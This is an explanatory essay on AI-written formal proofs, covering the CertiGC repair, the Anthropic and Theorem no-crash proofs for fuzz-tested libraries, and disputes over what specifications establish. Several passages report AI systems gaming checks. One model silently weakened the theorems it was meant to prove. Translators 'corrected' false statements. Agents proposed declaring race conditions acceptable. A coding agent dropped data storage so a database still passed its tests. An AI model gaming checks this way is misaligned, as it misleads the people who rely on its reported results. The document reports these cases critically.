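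It was also unclear which changes a repair tool should handle. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the lack of data on proof engineers' changes as a barrier to useful tools. Ringer and three colleagues collected some for REPLica (2020) by recording a month of work by Coq users. According to *What's in a Proof?* (2025), more than 75% of the recorded proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications. Observations of experts in two other verification languages, made for the 2025 study, gave similar results. A tool that may change only the proof can therefore handle just part of the work.

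An agent can also change the definitions. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes using Codex to repair the proof of CertiGC, a garbage collector, which is a program that frees memory no longer in use. CertiGC groups objects by age and can collect the youngest without searching all the older ones. Its original proof assumed that programs never modify an object after creating it, so an old object could never point to a younger one.

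Wang wanted to allow modification. But an old object might then hold the only pointer to a young one, and the collector could free the young object while the program still needed it. The new version therefore keeps a list of pointers from old objects to young ones and follows them during collection. The change made a central invariant of the old proof false. Codex proposed a new invariant, that every such pointer is on the list, and Wang judged that the collector should guarantee this.

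The repair took 12 days in April and May 2026. Codex was active for 59.3 hours and received 415 prompts, or about one every nine minutes, so it needed close supervision. Wang's team had been preparing the code and parts of the proof since November 2024. Wang gives no estimate of how long the repair would have taken without Codex.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, a review found that the specification of the C code still assumed that no old object points to a younger one, an assumption carried over from the earlier, human-written proof. The new proof was valid, but it excluded the case that the new code was meant to handle. Removing the assumption and tidying up the rest took another 81 prompts.

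Agents can also introduce this kind of mistake themselves. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that silently replaced the statements it was supposed to prove with easier ones. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) uses the term "theory drift" for a series of edits that each look acceptable but together change the problem. To guard against this, Wang let Codex add lemmas freely but required discussion before it changed a definition. A reviewer can then concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements, which are much shorter than the proofs, but the reviewer still has to understand the system.

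Other broken proofs are easy to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether proofs survive when the program is reorganised without changing what it does. A fixed rule that edits a single name repaired 109 of the 142 failures that came from the program's new structure. In most of these cases, the proof only needed to mention a new helper function. AI-written proofs held up better than the benchmark's reference proofs. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, AI-written proofs survived 43.0% of the changes, while reference proofs survived 10.8%.

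*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents ACDC, a tool that fixes bugs in a compiler and then updates any correctness proofs that the fix affects. Its developers know of no earlier work in which an automatic code repair led to an automatic proof update.

When a design changes, it may now be cheaper for some specifications to write a new proof than to repair the old one. Agents in TLAPS-Bench began every run with no memory of earlier ones, and a team could afford to spend $11 on a new proof after each change. This works only for properties that agents can prove reliably, and it would not help with seL4, where each theorem depends on thousands of others.

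No published study seems to have tracked AI proof repair through many successive changes to a project. Such a study would need to count the changes that required proof repairs, as AWS did for its cryptographic library. It would also need to report how many of the repairs AI agents completed without help, and how long people spent checking that the theorems still meant the same thing.

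## Anthropic and Theorem: proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The agents in TLAPS-Bench proved properties of models, so somebody still had to compare the models with the code. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about compiled programs. These proofs don't require a separate model of each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, mainly that certain programs built from them will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 MB.

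Nobody had to write a new specification for each library. The project took its properties from tests that the libraries already had.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and reports any that make it crash. Programmers write only a short part of the test. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, that part might pass an array of bytes to the parser, turn the result back into text and free the memory. A fuzzing tool supplies the bytes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that all 123 libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs such tests on open-source software.

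A test like this does not define what the parser should return. It relies on a rule that suits almost any library, that no input should crash it. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about the compiled test program. For a program B, the theorem is roughly:

*For every input x shorter than 64 MB, B started on x exits normally.*

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could try them all. If a bug appears only when an eight-byte field has one particular value, a fuzzer that guessed the field at random a million times a second would need about 585,000 years on average to find it. Real fuzzers do much better because they keep and modify inputs that reach new code, but they can still miss a rare combination, whereas a proof has to cover every value of the field.

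EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions among the outcomes that the proofs exclude. Excluding crashes alone would not exclude memory-safety errors, because processors don't check array bounds, so a program can write past the end of an array, damage other data and keep running. Programmers looking for such errors usually compile in extra checks that stop the program at the first bad access. If "exits normally" is meant literally, the theorem also rules out endless loops, which makes it partly a liveness property, a kind that Specula's invariants very rarely included.

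Programmers can use assertions to specify additional properties to prove. For example, the author of a test for a compression library could add an assertion that compressing the input and decompressing the result returns the original bytes. A fuzzer would check this only for the inputs it tried, whereas a proof would establish it for all inputs under the limit. The author would be writing a specification in ordinary C, without having to learn Rocq.

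Other projects have also stopped writing properties one at a time. Volunteers and companies had been adding handwritten contracts to the Rust programming language's standard library, but the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that this levelled off around October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. A tool called Autoharness now finds every eligible function and calls it with symbols in place of actual inputs, much as SAW does for Amazon's encryption code. Theorem had earlier built a generator for a different task, translating Rocq code into Lean. Its *lf-lean* describes how the generator takes any piece of Rocq source and derives a theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. People write the generator once and can then apply it to any amount of code.

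A generated property can only be as strong as the rule used to generate it. "The translation behaves like the original" is a strong rule because the original determines every detail of the correct behavior. "The program does not crash" is a much weaker rule, but it can be used when there is no original to compare with.

### Modelling the processor and Linux

Proving something about a compiled program requires a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. The project used RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly small and regular set of instructions. A state in such a model describes the contents of memory and of the registers (the processor's few dozen storage slots). Each instruction changes that state. An addition, for example, reads two registers, writes the sum to a third and moves on to the next instruction.

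The program also makes requests to the operating system, Linux, to read input, get memory and exit, so the model has to include their effects. EconoTimes describes the modelled program as a single-threaded static binary with a fixed memory budget. A static binary contains all the code the program needs, including the parts of the standard C library it uses.

This model is part of what everyone has to trust. If it gave the wrong result for one instruction, Claude could prove a false claim about a real program, and Rocq would accept the proof. But all 239 proofs share the same model, so it is practical to examine it closely. The same is true of the rule for turning a test into a theorem.

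A proof about compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, which the seL4 team needed a separate proof to do. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to verify binaries, and adds that one method then works for many programming languages and for hand-optimised machine code.

A higher-level proof can miss bugs in the code that supports a program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that a Lean program uses when it runs. A static binary includes this code, so a theorem about the whole binary has to cover it too.

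### Proving, patching and proving again

When a proof attempt gets stuck, the program may have a bug. Suppose a JSON parser reaches the letter u in an escape such as `\u00e9` and reads the next four bytes as digits. If the input is n bytes long and the u is at position i, counting from zero, the parser reads up to position i + 4, so the proof must show that i + 4 is at most n − 1. But at this point we know only that i is at most n − 1, which doesn't imply that i + 4 is.

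The missing fact makes it easy to find an input that breaks the parser. If the input is a quotation mark, a backslash and a u, then n is 3 and i is 2, and the parser reads positions 3 to 6, which are all past the end of the input. A patch makes the parser report an error whenever fewer than four bytes remain. After the patch, i + 4 is at most n − 1 on every path that reaches the read, and the proof can continue.

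Claude wrote patches as well as proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, checked the proofs. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that hundreds of bugs were found this way. Fuzzing had missed them all. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and others were logic errors.

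However, a theorem about a patched library helps users only once the patch reaches the version they install. Some maintainers respond slowly or have stopped responding. In a review of cJSON, a small C library for reading and writing JSON, Joshua Rogers lists 33 security issues and describes reports of memory errors that have gone unanswered for years. Some of those reports have a working patch in the same discussion thread. cJSON is one of the libraries with a proof. Rogers' issues don't necessarily contradict that proof, since they may be in functions that the fuzz test never calls, or in code that a patch changed before the proof.

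Patches also need review, because the theorem can hold even when a repair is bad. For example, a parser that rejected every input would never crash, and a patch could stop an assertion from failing by deleting it. Ordinary tests would catch a parser that rejects everything, but perhaps not a deleted assertion.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the trusted components, and has invited others to check them. It is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, according to EconoTimes. The 239 successes therefore come from a longer list, and the number is not a success rate.

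### 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C

The proof for cJSON has about 630,000 lines and covers 391 lines of C. That is an enormous ratio compared with seL4's.

| | seL4 | cJSON |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | 391 lines of C |
| Refinement or no-crash proof | 165,000 lines of Isabelle | About 630,000 lines of Rocq |
| Lines of proof per line of C | 22 | About 1,600 |
| Level of the code | C source | RISC-V machine code |
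| What the proof establishes | The kernel does only what its specification allows | The test program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB |

So cJSON's proof is about 73 times as long as seL4's for each line of C, although it establishes much less. One reason is that machine code has more steps than C. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, which is fairly close to seL4's 22 lines per line of C.

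The linked library code probably explains much of the rest. If the cJSON program also has around 18,000 instructions, and each line of C becomes ten instructions, then the 391 lines account for less than a quarter of the program. Most of the remaining instructions would come from the C library and the startup and exit code. Comparing the length of the proof with cJSON's own line count would then be misleading, because much of the proof is about other code.

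AI-written proofs may also be long because nobody has much reason to shorten them. An engineer who will have to repair a proof later tries to keep it tidy. But a clumsy proof can still pass Rocq's check, and people who trust Rocq need to read only the theorem, the test and the model of the machine.

The project produced about 180 million lines, an average of 753,000 for each of the 239 entry points. People working at the pace of the original seL4 proofs, about 15,000 lines a year, would need 12,000 years to write that much. In practice they would have looked for a shorter argument, so this figure measures the volume of text, not the labour saved.

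Anthropic put the time at a few weeks, EconoTimes reports. The post has 15 authors. If all of them had worked full-time for six weeks, the total would be 90 person-weeks, or about two working days per entry point. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's figure may not include building the model of the machine, and some authors may have contributed little time. Even several times as much labour could still be less than the 11 person-years that the seL4 proofs took.

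Computing costs come on top of that. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. If Claude wrote each line of proof once, at an assumed ten tokens a line, the average entry point would take about 7.5 million tokens and cost about $190 at an assumed price of $25 per million. The true cost could be many times higher, because an agent also uses tokens to read code and error messages and to make failed attempts. On the other hand, a script can produce repetitive lines of proof for almost nothing. Proof length is therefore a poor guide to cost here, as it was when planning the work on seL4.

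### What the theorem leaves out

A program can satisfy the no-crash theorem and still give wrong answers. For example, a JSON parser could read 1.5 as 15 and exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. But a search can't prove that a program has no logic bugs. To prove that, somebody would first have to write down the implicit rules.

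The theorem also covers only the code that the fuzz test can reach. The 239 entry points across 123 libraries average about two per library, but many libraries offer dozens of functions. cJSON's main source file is several times longer than 391 lines, so the proof presumably leaves out most of it. The theorem doesn't cover programs that use the library differently, such as by calling functions in another order.

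OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks that the project did not formalise. The 64 MB limit also excludes bugs that need a larger input, such as a 32-bit counter that overflows after two or four billion bytes.

Most people also run these libraries on other processors, where the same C code can behave differently. For example, whether C's basic character type can hold negative numbers depends on the platform. It normally can on the x86 processors in most PCs, but not on RISC-V. The byte for "é" in an older Western European encoding is therefore 233 on RISC-V and −23 on x86. A program that uses this byte as an index into a 256-entry table works on RISC-V, but on x86 it reads memory before the start of the table. A correct proof about the RISC-V version would not reveal this bug.

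The RISC-V proofs are still good evidence about the source code, because most memory errors don't depend on such details. Proving the x86 version would remove the doubt, but x86 instructions are notably harder to model. Leip describes what is thought to be the first published proof to cover a whole Linux program on x86, including the standard C library. Leip's group combined language models with guidance from human experts, and its result covers a single program so far.

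### Programs with a fuller specification

In a few cases the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. The standard contains requirements that a no-crash theorem doesn't cover. For instance, the first two bytes of a compressed file, read as a single number, must be divisible by 31. A file that begins with the bytes 120 and 156 passes, because 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876 = 31 × 996. A decompressor that skipped this check would accept damaged files without crashing.

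As with Amazon's encryption library, a public standard had already settled what correct behaviour is, so somebody only had to express it in Rocq.

The project's other example had no such standard. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the usual implementation of Python. CPython is itself a large program, so the proof had to rely on a written description of what CPython does, and that description could be wrong.

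To check the description against CPython, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves up to about 850 disagreements. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. Since the new interpreter provably follows the description, each disagreement is a case where the description and CPython differ. AWS tested Cedar in a similar way. The method can be automated, but it relies on random testing because the proof can't cover this step.

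Google DeepMind has proved much richer properties of one program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. No generic rule would produce a property like that. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs without help.

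The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model. This trusted part is more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification. The agents did the proving, but anyone who relies on the result still has to review the trusted part, which takes knowledge of both cryptography and machine code.

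### When the library or the compiler changes

Each theorem is about one exact binary. If a programmer adds an instruction near the start, all later code moves to new addresses, and a proof that mentions those addresses no longer applies. A new compiler version can have the same effect even if the source is unchanged. Small changes are therefore more disruptive than they were for seL4, where a rewrite inside one C function usually left most of the proof intact.

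| What changes | The test | The theorem | The proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | Same | Same statement about a new binary | Needs at least partial replacement |
| Code inside the library | Same | Same statement about a new binary | Needs at least partial replacement |
| The function that the test calls | Somebody edits it | Follows from the edited test | Needs replacement |
| A new function that the test never calls | Same | Does not cover the new function | May break anyway, because addresses move |

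The specification, by contrast, needs little upkeep. The libraries' developers maintain the fuzz tests anyway, and a test that calls a function in an outdated way often fails to compile, much as ShardStore's reference models did. The weak point, shown in the last row of the table, is that if a test doesn't cover new code, the proof won't cover it either, and no error will warn the developers. The same thing happened with Amazon's handshake proofs, which didn't cover the code for resuming a session.

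How much of an old proof remains valid depends on how Claude organised it. If a lemma about a memory-copying routine holds for any address, it could remain valid after the routine moves. Many of the 239 programs must contain the same C library routines, so a proof written this way would also save work across programs. One aim of Leip's group is a reusable workflow for C-library code on x86.

Theorem's work on translation suggests another way to save effort. Theorem argues that much of programming consists of changing code without changing its behaviour. If an agent proves that a new binary behaves exactly like the old one, the theorem proved about the old binary also holds for the new one. This would work for a compiler upgrade, but a bug fix changes behaviour on purpose, so at least the affected part would need a new proof.

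Claude's patches are some indirect evidence that proving code again after it changes is practical, since Claude had to complete a proof for the changed code each time. But Claude made these changes to finish a proof, and most were small, so releases written by people with other aims would be a harder test.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written by language models, comes closer to one. Its developers specified each algorithm in Lean, had language models write assembly code for six kinds of processor, and proved that every version computes what the specification requires and takes the same time whatever the secret data is. They then kept rewriting the assembly to make it faster. They are confident making the code as complicated as they like because the proofs have to hold for each new version. The specifications could stay the same throughout, like the one for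 HMAC in Amazon's library.

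## The Claude Agent SDK: bugs found by formalisation, and the dispute over what it established

Anthropic and Theorem could start from fuzz tests, and Amazon's cryptographers from public standards, but much ordinary software has no comparable starting point. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, tried formalising software of this kind. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), he had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which appear only when events happen in an unlucky order.

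The replies soon split between readers who concluded that verification now took only a prompt and others who concluded that nobody knew what such proofs verified. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomed the attention to formal methods but called it nonsense to expect them to solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all.

It is unclear how the agent chose what to model, whether anyone reviewed the models, how many suspected bugs were false alarms, what the run cost, and how many of the 16 changes the maintainers accepted. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents, shows how one outside developer understood the method. With it, an agent builds models of selected parts of the code, checks their properties, traces each counterexample to lines of source code, and helps reproduce and fix the bugs that can really occur.

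These gaps matter little if the aim is to find bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a person can check a bug report directly. A programmer who reads one of the 16 pull requests can see whether the code misbehaves, even if the Lean model behind it was poor. The claim that a library has no more bugs of a given kind is much harder to check, because it depends on the whole model and on the exact property.

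### One race condition and three ways to miss it

An invented race condition shows how an agent can formalise code, pass every check and still miss the bug. Suppose a library sends numbered requests to another process and waits for the responses. For each request, it sends the message and then creates a handler, the piece of code that will receive the response. If a response arrives and no handler exists for its number, the library discards it. A response nearly always takes longer than creating a handler, so the library works. But occasionally the response is faster:

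1. The library sends request 7.
2. Response 7 arrives, and the library discards it because there is no handler.
3. The library creates handler 7 and waits forever.

An accurate model has separate actions for sending, creating the handler and receiving the response. The property should be that the library never waits for a response it has already discarded. TLC would find the violation in three steps. The agent might instead write one of the following.

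| What the agent writes | Why the check passes |
|---|---|
| A model in which one action both sends the request and creates the handler | No response can arrive between the two, so the faulty order does not exist in the model |
| The property "the library delivers or discards every response" | The model is accurate, but the property accepts the lost response |
| The theorem "if the handler exists before the response arrives, the library delivers the response" | The theorem is true, but it assumes that the bug does not happen |

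The first mistake is the one in the old ZooKeeper specification, which combined two updates that the code makes separately. An engineer can detect this kind of mistake with trace validation, or by running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Where possible, Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have a conventional program translate the code into the model by fixed rules. Fixing a wrong rule corrects every model made with it, whereas a language model may misread each piece of code in a different way. In Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne used AI to model two production Raft libraries, and treated whether the models matched the software as a separate question.

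None of these methods would catch the second mistake, because the model matches the code. The code discards responses that have no handler, and an agent with no other evidence may take that to be the intended rule. Specula also relies on the code as evidence for most of its invariants. Wayne describes a more explicit form of the same mistake in his newsletter, Computer Things. When model checking revealed a race condition, the agent would often suggest "fixing" it by declaring race conditions acceptable.

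Tolmach and Klaus give a real example of the third mistake, from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Its developers gave Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, none of which is 5. Because no x satisfies the theorem's condition, Lean accepts the theorem, and would also accept it with 52 or 1,000 in place of 51.

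An agent under pressure to finish has an incentive to make such mistakes, because weakening a statement is easier than proving it. Agents can game tests in the same way. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, yet the database still passed its tests.

### How much work is left when proofs are cheap

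Nine months before Cherny's post, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. For most systems, he argued, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, but language models are learning to do so. A model's invented steps do little harm, because the proof checker rejects them and the agent tries again.

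AI also increases the demand for proofs. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it, and he imagines programmers no longer looking at the code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. The last obstacle would then be cultural, since people would have to realise that formal methods had become practical.

Tolmach and Klaus reply that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, for example, someone must decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items come out in the order they went in, or that no thread can block the others. Someone must also decide which operations to treat as indivisible and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime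 Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to the specification. He adds that writing one is vastly quicker than writing a proof by hand, so the disagreement is about how much work the specification will take.

For a rough estimate from the seL4 figures, suppose AI had cut the work on the two refinement proofs by 99% and left the specification work unchanged.

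| | Actual effort | With proofs at a hundredth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 0.6 person-years | 0.6 person-years |
| Proofs | 11 person-years | 0.1 person-years |
| Total | 11.6 person-years | 0.7 person-years |
| Specifications' share of the total | 5% | 84% |

So both sides would be right, since specification can become the bottleneck even as the total work falls by 94%. That estimate is too favourable to Kleppmann's side, however, because the published figures count much of the work of correcting the specification as proof. If a tenth of the 11 person-years counted as proof was specification work that people would still have to do, the total would be about 1.8 person-years, a saving of about 85%.

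Some requirements are hard to specify however much time is available. Wayne's example is an app that recognises birds, which nobody can prove correct without a formal definition of a bird. Other properties are precise but can't be stated directly in TLA+, because TLA+ properties apply to each run of a system separately. One example is that a phone uses no more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode, which compares two runs. Many security properties also compare runs, such as the rule that secret data must not influence what an outsider sees. An engineer can sometimes get round this limit by modelling two copies of the system side by side, but must first know that the property is needed.

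### Detecting a wrong specification

Kleppmann also expects AI agents to help with specifications by translating between formal and natural language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. Tolmach and Klaus cite measurements that suggest the risk is considerable. In one experiment, an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled in 89.5% of cases but had the right meaning in only 60.5%. The FaithformBench developers found that every specially trained translator they tested silently "corrected" false statements, as Kimina did, and that the translators best at handling true statements did it most.

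In another experiment, AI-written specifications for Verus, the verification tool for Rust, left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models asked to judge the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

If both error rates applied to the same job, about 29 of every 100 statements would compile but be wrong. A judge that missed a quarter of those would accept about seven, along with the 60 or so correct ones, so roughly one in ten accepted statements would still be wrong. The two experiments used different languages and tasks, so this estimate indicates only the scale of the problem.

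People also miss wrong specifications. They missed the outdated assumption in the CertiGC proof and the error in MongoDB's transaction specification. These are individual cases, so they don't give an error rate to compare with the one for AI judges.

A reviewer can judge a specification by trying it on short examples whose correct verdict is obvious, instead of reading its formulas. For the invented library, a programmer could judge three histories and compare the verdicts with those of three candidate properties.

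| History | Programmer | "Delivers or discards every response" | "Delivers every response" | "Never waits for a response it has discarded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send, create handler, deliver response | Acceptable | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Send, discard response, create handler | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Send, create handler, cancel the request, discard response | Acceptable | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

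The second history shows that the first property is too weak, and the third shows that the second property is too strict. Only the last property matches the programmer's judgement on every history. An agent could search for histories on which its candidate properties give different results and ask the programmer about those. The programmer would then answer a few concrete questions without learning TLA+, although someone or something would still have to think of the unusual history.

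Mathematicians have refined definitions in much the same way. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. For a picture frame the result is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside it is 4. Euler's proof assumed that a solid has no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed about a century of such counterexamples to arrive at a definition that rules these out.

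Two other checks are easy to automate. A tool can look for at least one case that satisfies a theorem's assumptions, which would have caught the theorem about 3ˣ = 5. An engineer can also plant a bug and see whether the property fails, as Amazon's verification team did. Neither check catches every flaw. The first would miss the assumption that the handler exists before the response arrives, because that assumption holds in most runs.

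Short properties about a program's overall effect are the easiest to review. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, whose developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Any programmer can see that this is desirable, but a program that returned its input unchanged would also have this property, so someone still has to ask what else the software is for. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that most software's purpose lies in how it interacts with the outside world, which makes this problem hard to solve with a better programming language.

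### The objections of 1979

Much of this dispute is older than language models. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, restate it, use it and correct its mistakes, and that this will never happen with program proofs because they are too long and dull for anyone to read.

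Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, returned to the 1979 paper because AI coding has revived interest in verification. Gavran gives three reasons for the revival. AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand, so people need another way to be sure the programs work. AI also makes verification faster and easier to fit into software development. And once programs are quick to write, the remaining gains lie in making sure they are correct. Faster verification answers the old complaint about labour. But the 1979 complaint that nobody would read the proofs may now extend to the programs, since perhaps nobody reads those either.

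AI has weakened the practical objections most. De Millo and colleagues thought a programmer would never be able to give an automatic verifier a 300-line program and return hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Claude's proof for the cJSON library is far longer, at about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. De Millo and colleagues also complained that program proofs are "long and involved but shallow". Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes them in almost the same terms, as theorems that need little deep mathematics but many tedious steps. In Helwer's account, automated provers improved so much in the summer of 2026 that a company can now pay for a decent chance of getting such a proof. Model checking used to offer perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort, but that advantage may no longer hold.

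Another objection was that a proof might not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. Reply capabilities affected the seL4 proof in a way that showed how serious this could be. The problem matters less if an agent can write a new proof for a few dollars, but so far agents can do this only for some properties.

The objection about unread proofs is harder to assess. People don't have to read a proof if a checker verifies every step, but they do have to trust the checker. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one. DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, point to a series of bugs in Lean that came to light in the summer of 2026. Lean and an independent checker both accepted an invalid, AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, so Kleppmann's claim was too strong. But a faulty checker is easier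 to deal with than millions of unread lines, because developers can fix it once and rerun every proof. Keles reports that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

DeMillo and Lipton also object that an unreadable proof conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and no understanding. They have mathematics in mind, where people read proofs to learn from them. The user of a library mostly wants to know whether it will lose a response, so one bit may be enough if the proof verifies the right property.

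AI doesn't remove the objections about specifications. According to the 1979 paper, a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so somebody must at some point take an informal step between them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) restates this argument for a time when checking proofs takes almost no effort. Proving that a specification matches another formal description leaves open whether that description means what was intended. Eventually a person has to judge that without further proof.

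De Millo and colleagues also argued that a match between program and specification has value only if people derived the two independently. They were thinking of programmers who adjust each to fit the other. If an agent writes the specification from the code, the two are not independent at all. Such a specification can still reveal places where the code contradicts itself, as Specula's invariants can. Race conditions are often contradictions of this kind, which may be why Cherny's run found so many bugs.

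Their remark that the specifications of real systems change "daily or hourly" also still applies. An agent can rewrite a specification after every change, but someone has to say whether the new behaviour is intended. Proving only that programs don't crash avoids this question but establishes much less.

The last objection is to the word "VERIFIED". A programmer who sees it doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, and may remove safeguards, believing that nothing can fail. Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had no special provision for handling run-time errors because its designers expected none. Kleppmann's idea that people could stop looking at the code carries a similar risk. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptography.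 Cryspen answered with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

AI makes this objection stronger. Keles argues that people used to assume the properties proved of "a formally verified microkernel" weren't trivial, because researchers' reputations depended on such work and because others had reviewed it and built on it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean (2026)* argues that in mathematics, the 1979 authors were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. In software, that process now has to handle far more proofs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and wants people to drop the phrase and state which properties of which system they have proved.

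### Learning from writing the specification

Many practitioners value a specification mainly for what its author learns, which Helwer's clients missed by paying a consultant to write theirs. Berry and Wing (1984) offered an explanation of this benefit after comparing two successful ways of producing software, writing a specification first and building a prototype first. In both, the programmers have thought the problem through once before they write the final program, and Berry and Wing suggest that this may matter more than anything else about either method. If an agent writes both the specification and the code, the programmers may not think the problem through at all.

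One reply is that the bugs get fixed even if programmers learn nothing. Tolmach and Klaus observe that formalising code forces a language model, as well as a person, to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. Cherny's 16 pull requests would be just as useful to users if no programmer had learned anything from them. But the next programmer to change the library would know no more than the last one about the order in which responses can arrive.

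Another reply is that people can do the thinking and leave the notation to an agent. Computer Things reports that agents are good at turning a description of a property into TLA+, which beginners find difficult, but that the description has to be quite precise already. At MongoDB's second workshop, engineers worked this way on their own designs, and some discovered ambiguities. Berry and Wing's explanation supports this division of labour, since a prototype seems to teach programmers as well as a specification does, even though it contains no formal logic. The programmer of the invented library has to decide whether it may ever discard a response before the handler exists. That decision takes no knowledge of Lean, and the agent can't find the answer in the code.
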